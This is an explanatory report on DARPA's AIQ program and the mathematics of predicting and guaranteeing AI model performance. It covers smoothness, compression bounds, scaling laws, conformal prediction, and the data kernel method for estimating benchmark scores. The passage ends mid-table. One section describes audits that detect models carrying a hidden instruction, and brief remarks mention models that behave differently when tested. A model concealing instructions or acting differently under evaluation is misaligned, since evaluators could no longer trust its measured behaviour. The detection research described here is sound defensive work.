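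The program has also tried to interest outside researchers. According to Kitware, the July 2026 workshop in Seoul accepted more than 100 papers. Its organizers asked many of AIQ's questions and made a similar distinction between performance on single questions, families of tasks, and broad capabilities that depend on a model's design, training and size. ICML's list of planned results includes a white paper with a checklist for designing benchmarks and a set of challenge problems.

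AIQ is running later than DARPA first planned. With the planned January 2025 start, the first phase would have ended in July 2026. HigherGov's *HR001125CE017* (2025) lists a start date of May 9, 2025 for Kitware's contract, an initial period ending on November 9, 2026, and a possible extension to May 2028. The initial period accounted for about $2 million of the $3.7 million total, so the rest presumably depends on whether DARPA goes ahead with the second phase. Kitware's August 2026 account gives no scores for any theory, but the first phase still had more than two months left.

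## The mathematics behind AIQ's guarantees

To predict a model's score on new questions, researchers have to show how those questions relate to the ones evaluators have already asked. DARPA let AIQ's theory teams choose their own mathematics but suggested starting points in its solicitation. It suggested smoothness, information bounds and scaling laws for specific problems, theories of how skills combine for classes of problems, and mathematical models of the transformer for choosing an architecture. The papers DARPA cited on these subjects predate AIQ, and researchers with other funding produced at least one of the strongest results since then.

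### Smoothness

Suppose that f(x) is the chance that a model answers question x correctly and that d(x, y) measures how far apart two questions are. The function f is Lipschitz continuous, which is a precise way of being smooth, if some number L satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

for every pair of questions. If a model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time, a new wording is 0.1 away and L is 2, the two chances differ by at most 0.2. The model will therefore get the new wording right at least 70 percent of the time. If L is 50, the bound is 5, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1. Even with L at 2, AIQ's 5 percent target would require a new wording within about 0.02 of the old one.

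The hard part is finding L. Testing pairs of questions gives only a lower bound on L, because an untested pair might differ more. A guarantee has to come from the network's structure, which limits how fast the model's output changes but not how fast the correct answer changes.

In an ordinary network, L is at most the product of the constants of its layers. Ten layers that can each double a difference allow a factor of 1,024 overall, so engineers who want a useful bound train every layer to have a constant of 1 or less. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of work on such networks, mostly for images. Once L is known, a single run of the network gives a radius within which the label can't change:

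r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

If "panda" scores 3.0, "gibbon" scores 1.6 and L is 1, the radius is about 0.99, measured as the ordinary distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images. If L is 100, the radius shrinks to 0.01. As with other proofs about small changes to an image, the label stays the same within the radius but may be wrong.

Language models are harder because they use attention, an operation that lets each token (a word or part of one) draw on the others. Attention multiplies the input by itself, so when the numbers in the input are large, a small change can have a very large effect, and no single L works for all inputs. Researchers can find an L if they limit the size of those numbers, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that this L grows with the length of the text.

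Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the transformer's design and limited the size of its weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and L below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21 percent of the time, against 39.4 percent for an unrestricted model. To match the unrestricted model's accuracy, they had to let the bound on L rise to 10²⁶⁴. The resulting network probably behaves much better in practice than this bound suggests, since its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted model. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of the standard image networks.

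Randomized smoothing does not require knowing L. An engineer adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. A larger majority gives a larger certified radius. This works even with black-box access, but it needs many runs for each answer, and the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. It also suits images better than text, because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts.

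There is no obvious way to measure the distance between texts either. "Is it safe to mix these drugs?" and "Is it unsafe to mix these drugs?" differ by two letters but have opposite answers. Two questions that share almost no words can also mean the same thing. DARPA cites a personal communication from the statistician Carey Priebe for smoothness, and the solicitation does not specify a distance. Data kernel methods are an attempt to derive distances from models' answers instead.

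### Compression and information bounds

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that someone fixed before drawing the test questions. It doesn't apply to the training data, because training picks, from a vast number of possible models, one that happens to do well on those data. Compression bounds add a charge for this choice. There are only 2^C different descriptions of C bits, so if the trained model has one of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ

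true error ≤ training error + √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ),

where m is the number of independent training examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) puts this in words: a model's expected risk is at most its risk on the training data plus a term for how compressible it is.

For a whole language model, the term the bound adds for model size is usually too large to be useful. Four billion parameters of 16 bits each take 64 billion bits. With 456,000 examples, the added term would be about 220. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

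In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) avoided this problem for a model that has had extra training. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and trained it on problems whose answers a program can check. Only the change to the base model counts toward C, because the base model already existed. An update of 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte, would add only about 7 percentage points.

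To get an update that small, they first trained a "teacher" version of the model without tight limits. They then trained a "student" version with far fewer adjustable numbers to learn from the teacher, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The penalty in the bound depends only on the final student, so the search for it could be as elaborate as they liked. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, they treated each answer as a fixed function of the question, the model and a separate list of random numbers.

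The method worked for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's and within 6 to 11 points of the student's actual score. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy. This is probably the best result of its kind for a language model, but it isn't an AIQ result; Zhu and colleagues credit Bridgewater AIA Labs and the computing facility CloudLab.

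The guarantee covers only new questions from the same source as the training questions. It also assumes that the base model had not learned from the training questions, which is hard to verify because many come from public collections. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody has shown such small updates work for models hundreds of times larger.

An ordinary test can also give a tighter bound. With 10,000 fresh questions, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 1.2 points and requires no compression. But the compression bound helps explain the score. An update of 6,000 bits can't store the answers to 456,000 problems, so if it makes the model much better at them, it must have captured something more general. That would help with one of AIQ's basic problems, distinguishing a model that has learned arithmetic from one that has memorized the answers.

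A model trained from scratch has no earlier version to subtract. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, therefore count tokens instead of documents. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computing power train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes three bits, the model's description comes to only about a tenth of a nat per token. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

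They bound the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. In their typical example, the training loss is about 2 and the bound adds 1.8, so the guaranteed loss is at most 3.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 14 percent for the right token, and a loss of 3.8 to about 2 percent. The guaranteed loss is far better than guessing but much worse than the training loss. Finzi and colleagues were mainly interested in how the bound changes with model size. In the open Pythia models, it improved as the models grew, partly because rounding the parameters degrades larger models less.

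A "non-vacuous" bound can still be very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, where guessing would score 15.62 and the model itself scores 7.37. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some of these guarantees apply only to a compressed copy of the model. One well-known bound holds for a version of Llama 2 with two bits per parameter, but not necessarily for the model people use. The bound of Finzi and colleagues concerns the next token after text that people wrote. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover long answers written by the model, where one early mistake changes everything that follows.

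Information bounds, which DARPA also mentions, have a similar form. For scores between 0 and 1, the average gap between training and test performance is at most √(I / 2m), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the training data and the trained model. A model that memorizes its data has a high I. Nobody can calculate I exactly for a large network, but Finzi and colleagues estimate an upper limit on it from the model's training record. They add up how much worse the model predicted each new token during training than the finished model would. The total grew roughly with the square root of model size. If that continues, a model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much text, will absorb about ten times as much information, or a tenth as much per token. This would explain why large models memorize less than their size suggests, but nobody has derived the trend from first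 principles.

### Scaling laws

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give it as

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is an estimate of how unpredictable text would be even to a perfect model. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is about 1.86. Making both numbers ten times larger lowers it to 1.73, a drop of only 7 percent. But the excess over 1.61 falls by half, from 0.25 to 0.12, and the excess is the part that reflects the model's shortcomings.

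Laws of this form have held across many orders of magnitude, and developers use them to decide how to allocate their computing budgets. But they are still curves fitted to past training runs. Their constants apply to one architecture and training method, and no theorem guarantees that the next model will follow the curve.

DARPA wants to relate loss to capabilities, which requires another step. Most task scores improve as loss falls, but Arora and Goyal note that two models with the same loss can perform somewhat differently. The average covers all kinds of text, and a particular ability, such as arithmetic, may affect only a tiny fraction of it. Researchers commonly fit a second, S-shaped curve that turns loss into accuracy. Suppose that the curve is

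accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(20(loss − 1.80))).

At a loss of 1.80 the model is right half the time, and at 1.78 it is right 60 percent of the time. An error of about 1 percent in a theory's predicted loss would therefore shift its predicted accuracy by ten points and miss AIQ's target. Where accuracy barely changes with loss, the same error would hardly matter. Predictions are therefore least reliable when an ability is appearing, which is when people most want them.

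Theorists would like to derive these laws instead of fitting them. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) observes that relatively little theory explains how model size, data and training steps jointly determine performance. AIQ has paid for some work on this, including *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), which acknowledges a DARPA grant whose number begins with "AIQ". The paper studies how depth, width, the amount of context and training time affect the performance of models that have to infer a numerical relationship from examples in their input. This task is much simpler than answering questions in English, and simple enough to analyze exactly.

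*Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) lists the same grant as support for an author with the initials C.P., presumably Cengiz Pehlevan of Harvard. That paper is about a simpler kind of network. Both papers are basic theory, and neither title suggests a guarantee for a deployed language model.

### How skills combine

Arora and Goyal try to explain why lower loss brings new abilities. They use the classic example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person knows that "they" refers to the councilmen. If a model is asked who feared violence and gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability, its excess loss on that question is ln 2, or about 0.69. Unclear pronouns are common, so a model can't get its excess loss very low without learning to resolve them.

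In Arora and Goyal's theory, an unknown process picks a few basic skills at random and produces a text that a reader can understand only by using all of them. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on multiple-choice questions about texts that need that skill. Its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on texts that need all of them. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on these questions closely track the model's excess loss, but they prove only a limited version of this. If the excess loss at some point in a text is ε, there is a two-choice question at that point that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). Halving ε from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers that limit from 20 to 14 percent. They admit that the questions in this proof are fairly artificial.

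To see what these assumptions imply, suppose there are 1,000 skills and every text needs four of them. There are about 41 billion possible sets of four, so ten million training texts can cover at most 0.024 percent of them. Suppose the trained model makes mistakes on 5 percent of new texts. Because the new texts combine skills at random, the average error rate over all the sets is also 5 percent. No more than one set in ten can then have an error rate of 50 percent or higher, or the average would be above 5 percent. The model must therefore be right more often than not on at least nine sets in ten, though almost none of them appeared in its training texts.

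Arora and Goyal use random graphs to prove a stronger result, that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. But the argument takes the model's success on new text from the scaling law and doesn't explain it. It also assumes that skills mix at random, whereas in real writing some skills, such as algebra and proof, occur together all the time and others almost never do. And an average doesn't show which combinations the model handles badly, so a hospital that needs a particular combination would still have to test the model on it.

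Some combinations of skills fail badly. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports tests on small language models, including ones with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had mastered various skills separately. Average accuracy was between 0.9 and 7.6 percent when a model had to apply two of these skills in a single call, whereas accuracy was 88 percent or higher when it could apply them in two separate calls. This doesn't refute Arora and Goyal, because skills for handling digits combined well with operations the models had met in training, with a median accuracy of 100 percent. But it shows that separate scores for two skills can be a very poor guide to how a model will do when it needs both at once.

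Another theory bears on the dispute over emergent abilities. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points with random links between them. A model can combine several skills if chains of links connect them all. If each skill has c links on average, the share γ of skills in the largest connected group satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ),

and the chance that a model can combine m skills is at least γᵐ. For four skills, this gives:

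| Average links per skill | Skills in the largest group | Minimum chance of combining four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | Almost none | About 0 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 1% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

Here a steady increase in links makes an ability appear suddenly, and the scoring does not cause the jump. If real models work like this, DARPA was wrong to treat the jumps as a product of bad metrics. The jump becomes smoother for tasks that mix easy and hard combinations, which may be why researchers see both sudden and gradual improvement. But they would have to identify and count a real model's links to predict when a jump will occur.

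### Mathematical models of transformers

For AIQ's hardest level, choosing an architecture before training, DARPA cites two papers that treat the transformer as a physical system. In *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues represent each token as a particle on the surface of a sphere and each layer as a short step in time. Attention pulls every particle toward a weighted average of all of them. In the simplest version, the weight that particle i gives to particle j is

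wᵢⱼ = e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ e^(β xᵢ·xₖ),

where xᵢ·xⱼ is 1 when two particles are in the same place and falls as they move apart, and β controls how strongly each one favors its neighbors.

Two particles 60 degrees apart have xᵢ·xⱼ = 0.5. If β is 1, each gives the other 38 percent of its weight, and they move together quickly. If β is 10, each gives the other less than 1 percent, and they hardly move. In simple versions of the model, all the particles eventually merge, although with a large β they can stay in separate clusters for a long time. Once they have merged, the network can no longer distinguish the tokens. A designer might use such a result to estimate how many layers are worth having.

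The other paper, *Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2022), uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material most efficiently from one arrangement to another. In ordinary attention, the weights from each token add up to 1, but most of the weight from all the tokens can go to a single one. A Sinkformer rescales the weights repeatedly until the weights to each token also add up to 1. The table of weights then has the form of a transport plan, so mathematicians can apply existing theorems to it.

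These proofs concern simplified networks. The particle model's simplest version uses the same fixed weights in every layer and leaves out the layers that process each token separately. A real transformer learns its weights, so two networks with the same architecture can move their tokens very differently. The theory predicts where particles go, but nobody has a general way to turn that into a score on a reasoning test, so nobody can yet use it to answer DARPA's question about whether Llama or Phi-2 would be better at logic. The AIQ-funded *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* comes closer in one respect, because it relates depth and width to performance on a task, though a very simple one.

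### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is not on DARPA's list, but it suits black-box access better than most of the methods that are. It adjusts how people use a model's answers, without changing the model, so that the answers are right at a chosen rate.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to produce a short list of diagnoses that includes the right one at least 90 percent of the time. The hospital collects 99 past cases that the model has not seen. For each case, it scores how implausible the model found the correct diagnosis. It takes the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new patient, the list consists of every diagnosis with a score at or below the cutoff.

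This works because the new patient is no different, statistically, from the earlier ones. If nobody can tell which of the 100 cases came last, the score of the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right diagnosis is on the list. In general,

P(the list contains the right answer) ≥ γ,

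where γ is the chosen rate. The model can be of any size or quality, though a bad model will need long lists.

Exchangeability is the assumption that every order of the cases is equally likely. It is slightly weaker than assuming that the cases are drawn independently from one source, but distribution shift violates both assumptions, for example when an epidemic begins or the hospital starts taking patients from another region.

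People also need to check which rate a guarantee controls. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) uses the same ranking argument to choose when a model should refuse to answer. With 99 past prompts, a developer who sets the cutoff at the 95th smallest risk score can expect the model to refuse no more than 5 percent of future prompts. This limits refusals but not the number of wrong answers. Dobriban wrote that such methods were mainly at the research stage and that mainstream products usually did not use them.

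A language model can give far too many possible answers to list. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model generate several answers and keeps some of them, using a setting λ that controls how cautious the selection is. The method chooses the smallest λ that succeeds often enough on past cases. A 90 percent guarantee based on 99 past cases requires the selection to include a correct answer in at least 90 of them. The guarantee also requires that, on average, more caution never makes the result worse. The paper applies the method to several tasks, including checking that a chatbot had asked enough clarifying questions and that a series of outputs from an AI agent included a correct one.

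Another of their examples is making sure that an image generator does not reproduce pictures from its training data, which resembles DARPA's worry about models that leak secret documents. But the guarantee is an average over ordinary requests, so it would not cover the unusual requests a spy would make.

Averages can also hide problems in ordinary use. A system that is right 98 percent of the time on five cases in six, and 50 percent of the time on the sixth, still meets a guarantee of 90 percent average accuracy. That guarantee offers little protection if the hard cases are the dangerous ones. A system can also meet its guarantee by declining to answer, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues allow when no other setting is cautious enough. Declining may be the right choice, but a buyer would want to know how often the system does it.

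### Proofs, fitted curves and large models

| Approach | Kind of result | Largest scale | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Proof | Useful mainly for image networks | A small L and a meaningful distance |
| Compression bounds | Proof, with a stated probability | About 4 billion parameters for task accuracy | New questions from the same source |
| Scaling laws | Fitted curve | The largest models | The trend continues |
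| Theory of skills | Proof that assumes a scaling law | No fixed size | Skills mix at random |
| Models of transformers | Proof | Simplified networks | The simplifications don't matter |
| Conformal prediction | Proof, with a stated probability | Any model | Exchangeable cases |

Scaling laws and conformal prediction, the two approaches that work at the scale of current models, use the least information about how a model operates. A scaling law needs little more than the model's size and the amount of training data, and conformal prediction needs only the model's outputs. That makes them practical for a customer with black-box access, but neither explains when and why a capability appears, which is also one of AIQ's goals. Methods based on analyzing the network's internals might explain this, but so far they give weak bounds or apply to much simpler systems.

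Combining the two practical methods would usually not give a valid guarantee for a developer's next model. A tester could record how far a scaling law's predictions were off for 99 earlier models and use the 95th smallest error as a margin for the next one. But the 95 percent guarantee requires the next model to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, and developers usually make it larger and often train it differently.

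## Predicting a model's scores from its answers alone

Someone who has only a model's answers can also compare them with the answers of other models whose scores are already known. The statistician Carey Priebe developed a method for doing this, called the data kernel perspective space, with Hayden Helm of Helivan Research and other colleagues. AIQ's solicitation cites a personal communication from Priebe on smoothness.

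The method is older than AIQ. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proved the method's main theorem, and *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) used the method to predict properties of models. AIQ paid for at least three later papers, which acknowledge the same award. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) predicted benchmark scores. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) extended this to models that had answered different questions. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) is an attempt to detect hidden features of AI systems,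 such as access to restricted documents.

### From answers to positions

The basic method has six steps:

1. Put the same m questions to each of n models, r times each.
2. Turn every answer into a vector, a list of numbers, with an embedding model. Engineers train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
3. Average the r vectors for each question. Model i then has a table X̄ᵢ with one row per question.
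4. Calculate the distance between every two models, Dᵢⱼ = ‖X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ‖ / √m, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
5. Give each model a point zᵢ in a space with few dimensions, choosing the points that make Σ (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − Dᵢⱼ)² as small as possible. This is called multidimensional scaling.
6. Fit a formula that predicts the known scores from the points, and apply it to the new model's point.

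For example, suppose each vector held only one number, and two models' averages differed by 1 on one question and by 7 on the other. The distance between the models would be √((1² + 7²) / 2) = 5.

The method infers the new model's score from how closely its answers resemble those of the other models, without anyone having to grade the new answers. This is useful when grading is expensive, but the prediction's accuracy is limited by how strongly resemblance and score are related.

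### A toy prediction

Suppose models A, B and C have distances of 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 3 between A and C. They fit exactly on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3. If they score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70 on a benchmark, the best-fitting formula is

score = 0.40 + 0.10 × position,

and a new model D at position 2 should score 0.60.

Now suppose D refuses to answer most of the questions. Its refusals don't resemble the other models' answers, so D might be 2 units along the line but 5 units to one side of it. A, B and C are all on the line, so we can't tell from them how the score changes away from it. A formula that ignores the sideways direction still predicts 0.60, although D's real score might be 0.05.

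A tester could at least notice that D is far from the other models, but would have no such sign of other failures. D might write out its working much as the others do but get the final number wrong, and an embedding model may give nearly the same vector to "the answer is 41" and "the answer is 42". The method would also misplace a model that behaves differently when tested.

Scores for very good models are also hard to predict. At position 8, the formula predicts an impossible score of 1.20. A simpler rule, which copies the score of the nearest known model, would predict 0.70 however good the new model was. Helm and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the paper on cached responses, but argue that most people are testing models well below the frontier or checking that a change has not made a model worse.

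### What the theorems prove

A model can give a different answer each time, so a tester who asks each question only a few times gets an imprecise position. The consistency theorem gives conditions under which this imprecision disappears. Let ψᵢ be model i's true position, the one it would have if the tester could average over all its possible answers, and let ψ̂ᵢ be the estimate. Let γᵢₖ be the total variance of the vectors for model i's answers to question k. The main condition is that, for every model,

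(1/r) · (γᵢ₁ + … + γᵢₘ)/m → 0 as r → ∞.

In words, the average variance per question must be small compared with the number of repeated answers. Then, for every pair of models,

‖ψ̂ᵢ − ψ̂ⱼ‖ − ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖ → 0 in probability,

which means that large errors in the distances become ever less likely. The theorem fixes only the distances, so the whole map may be rotated or shifted, which does no harm to the predictions. Several different maps may also fit the distances equally well, so the convergence holds only along some subsequence of values of r.

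If the number of questions also grows, the theorem needs the further assumption that the distances between models converge to the distances between fixed points. The 2024 papers divide by m instead of √m, which makes all the distances shrink to zero as questions are added, provided the vectors have bounded length. The theorem would still be true, but it would be useless because all the models would end up at the same point. Dividing by √m avoids this, and the same condition on the variance is enough.

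The main condition is easy to satisfy. A model's answers have a maximum length, so their variance is bounded, and the condition holds if r, the number of answers per question, is large enough. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, as many benchmarks require, one answer per question is enough.

Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, whose paper names no funder, divide by √m and estimate how many answers "large enough" means. With high probability, the error in the positions is at most a constant times

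n/√(mr) + (a term that shrinks like 1/r).

Other things being equal, doubling the number of models therefore requires about four times as many repeated answers to keep the first term the same. One test used 20 versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model, which behaved in only four distinct ways. Each version answered each of two questions about 3,800 times. The error was 0.0077, below the bound of 0.0184. In separate simulations, the researchers set one of the bound's constants to 0.0005 without deriving it, so those simulations are better evidence for the bound's shape than for its size.

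These theorems are about positions, but AIQ aims to predict scores. In a 2024 paper, Helm and colleagues proved that, with enough questions and repeated answers, a formula fitted to estimated positions predicts about as well as one fitted to the true positions. The proof does not establish how accurate predictions from the true positions are.

To close that gap, the paper on cached responses assumes that the score is Lipschitz, meaning that two models' scores differ by at most L times the distance between the models. In the toy case, if L is 0.10, D's score must be within 0.10 of both B's 0.50 and C's 0.70, so it is 0.60. If L is 0.20, D could score anything from 0.50 to 0.70. The three known models show only that L is at least 0.10. If D refuses to answer, it is more than 5 units from every known model, and an L of 0.20 allows any score from 0 to 1.

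Helm and colleagues also assume that new models come from a distribution that puts some probability near every possible model. With enough known models, one of them will then almost certainly be close to the new one, and copying its score will be more accurate than grading the new model on a few questions. The theorem doesn't specify how many known models are enough, and a tester with 90 of them and an unknown L can't use it to calculate a margin of error.

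### Predicting benchmark scores

The experiments therefore have to show how well the method works in practice. In the paper on cached responses, the researchers used four tasks from HELM-Lite, a public set of language model tests whose organizers keep every model's answers. Up to 95 models had taken each task. To predict one model's score, they hid the scores of its whole family, such as every version of Llama, and fitted a linear formula to positions in eight dimensions. They repeated this with 1,024 random sets of questions.

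The table gives the average error in points on a 100-point scale. "Graded" estimates use the model's score on the sampled questions, and "predicted" estimates use the model's position.

| Task | Guessing the other models' average | Graded, 16 questions | Predicted, 16 questions | Graded, 64 questions | Predicted, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 9.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Medicine | 13.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
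| Translation | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 23.4 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

In law, a single answer contributes almost nothing to the method's prediction. The method's average error is 9.0 points, and guessing the other models' average gives 9.3. Grading that one answer gives an error of 46.2 points, so the method's advantage over grading looks largest with a single question. In mathematics, one answer reduces the error from 23.4 points to 14.7, perhaps because a worked solution reveals more about a model than a choice from a short list.

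With more questions, the method is less accurate than plain grading in mathematics. Grading becomes more accurate with every question, but the error from using the positions shrinks only slowly. Helm and colleagues recommend mixing the two estimates, with more weight on grading as the number of questions rises. With 64 of the 437 mathematics questions, however, grading gets only about 15 percent of the weight, and the mixture's error of 6.1 points is still larger than that of grading alone.

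The results also depend on which questions the tester draws. With fewer than ten questions, some sets made the mixture worse than grading. The researchers reduced this risk by trying many sets on the known models and keeping the set whose positions best explained those models' scores. The choice of embedding model also changed the error, by about 20 percent with one question on one mathematics task.

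These predictions are good on average, but an average error of 3.4 points is compatible with an error of 15 points for an unusual model. Even a 3.4-point error would narrowly miss AIQ's 5 percent target for a model that scores 60 percent, because 5 percent of 60 is 3 points.

The basic method needs every model to have answered the same questions, which is rare outside curated leaderboards. In Every Eval Ever, a community collection of test results, 59 percent of pairs of models have no benchmark in common. The follow-up paper therefore compares answers to similar questions as well as identical ones. The similarity of models i and j is

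Aᵢⱼ = Σ w(q, q′) s(x, x′) / Σ w(q, q′),

where w measures how alike two questions are, s measures how alike the answers to them are, and the sums run over every pairing of a question that model i answered with one that model j answered. The squared distance between the models is then Aᵢᵢ + Aⱼⱼ − 2Aᵢⱼ. One model's answer about the speed of a train can now help to place another model that answered a question about a bus.

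Helm and colleagues tested this on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM-Lite, giving each model its own random questions. With one question per task, the new method had an average error of 13.7 points, compared with 17.1 for the original method and 29.2 for grading. With eight questions per task, grading did best, with an error of 9.2 points compared with 10.9 and 11.1 for the other two, and a mixture of grading and the new method reduced the error to 7.3. The new method did better on 45 models from Every Eval Ever, with an error of 7.0 points from one question, compared with 8.1 for grading with eight questions.

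The new method can predict a model's score on a task it has not been tested on, using its answers to other tasks. With ten models, the average error on HELM-Lite was 12.0 points, compared with 13.9 for a standard method that fills in missing scores without using the answers. With all 93 models, the two methods had almost equal errors.

The follow-up also proves that, with enough known models, the new method is very likely to be at least as accurate as the original, but the proof puts no limit on the error of either. The experiments may make the method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers removed answers at random to create gaps in the data. They acknowledge that gaps in real collections depend on who developed a model, when it came out and how well people expected it to do.

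### Synthetic translations

*Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (Browder, Duh and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to text generated to train other models. The paper lists no funder. The researchers used a system that translates English into Zulu, for which there is relatively little training text. They treated a human translator, each of ten repeated runs of the system, and each of its ten highest-ranked translations from a single run as a separate "model". Translations that the system ranked lower were generally farther from the repeated runs.

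They also checked whether English sentences with similar meanings stayed similar in Zulu. They picked four training sentences at random, marked out the region between them on a two-dimensional map, and found the ten unseen sentences closest to its center. If translation preserved the map perfectly, the machine translations of those ten should fall between the human translations of the four. Over 500 trials, an average of 5.47 of the ten did.

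Browder and colleagues reasonably conclude that translation at least partially preserves the geometry. But despite its title, the paper gives no bound on how good the translations are. Its theoretical support is the consistency theorem, which is about estimating positions. The paper leaves to future work how the synthetic text affects models trained with it.

### Detecting hidden properties

The formula in the last step can predict things other than benchmark scores. In the first experiment of the 2024 paper, Helm and colleagues made 550 models by adding statements about the statistician Ronald Fisher to the prompts of one Llama 2 model. Half the statements praised his work in statistics and half criticized his support for eugenics. The task was to predict how often each version would answer yes to "Was RA Fisher great?" from its answers to other questions about him. Predictions improved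 with more models and more questions. But the researchers had written only 50 statements and made the other 500 by adding the names of fruits to them, so nearly every version had close copies among the known models.

A more realistic experiment used 58 models from the family tree of AlphaMonarch-7B. Given enough questions, copying the toxicity or bias score of the nearest model on the map predicted a model's score more accurately than averaging the scores of its direct relatives. However, the known models still included those relatives, which makes the task easier than predicting scores for a family in which no model has been tested.

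Another experiment in the paper showed how much the choice of questions matters. The researchers trained 50 versions of Llama 2 on questions and answers from Yahoo Answers, but only half the versions saw material about politics, which was treated as the "sensitive" subject. The researchers could identify those versions about as well with ten questions about politics as with 50 on unrelated subjects.

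The classification paper turns this observation into a theorem. Suppose that two groups of models differ in a few basic ways, and that a randomly chosen question has a chance ρₗ of revealing nothing about difference l. After m questions, the probability that even the best classifier on the map does no better than chance is at most

ρ₁ᵐ + ρ₂ᵐ + … + (a term for having too few labeled models).

With one difference and ρ at 0.7, the first part is 2.8 percent after ten questions and less than 0.1 percent after 20. Asking more questions does not reduce the last term. In a simulation with ten differences, there were 1,024 possible types of model but only 100 examples to learn from, and the classifier performed close to chance regardless of the number of questions.

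This guarantee is proved and depends explicitly on the questions, but it is weak, because even a classifier that is right 51 percent of the time does better than chance. In the paper's stronger version, the best classifier comes close to the lowest possible error, but this requires the embedding to give each distinct answer a different vector. In both versions, a tester has to estimate ρ from data, and the last term has no definite size without further assumptions about the models.

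Helm and colleagues tried the approach on three kinds of audit. One repeated the Yahoo Answers experiment with 100 versions of a newer model. Another used 100 versions of Mistral Small, half of which had a hidden instruction to favor natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. The third used 120 versions of a smaller Mistral model that could look up documents about a fictional company, and some could also access restricted finance or personnel files.

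The researchers used only the models' answers, not the questions' content, to estimate which questions were informative. The estimates agreed only weakly with the intended division into relevant and irrelevant questions, but they were still useful. In the document audit, ten of the chosen questions brought the error close to zero, whereas about 20 of the rejected ones left it above 10 percent.

The researchers built every system in these audits themselves, using a single base model for each audit. They therefore had 80 correctly labeled examples to learn from, and the systems differed in little except the property they were looking for. An outside auditor of a commercial model would rarely have dozens of near-copies with known training data or hidden instructions.

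## How far the programs cover generative models and agents

The systems in the document audit could search a fictional company's files before they answered. That is about as close as AIQ's published work comes to agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by planning, using tools and acting. ANSR's drone is certainly an agent, but a generative model is at most one of its parts. In 2026, "agents" usually means systems in which a large language model makes the plan and chooses the tools. Neither program fully covers those systems.

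### ANSR, AI Forward and AIQ compared

| Effort | Type of system | Models studied | Answers or actions | Access to internals | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
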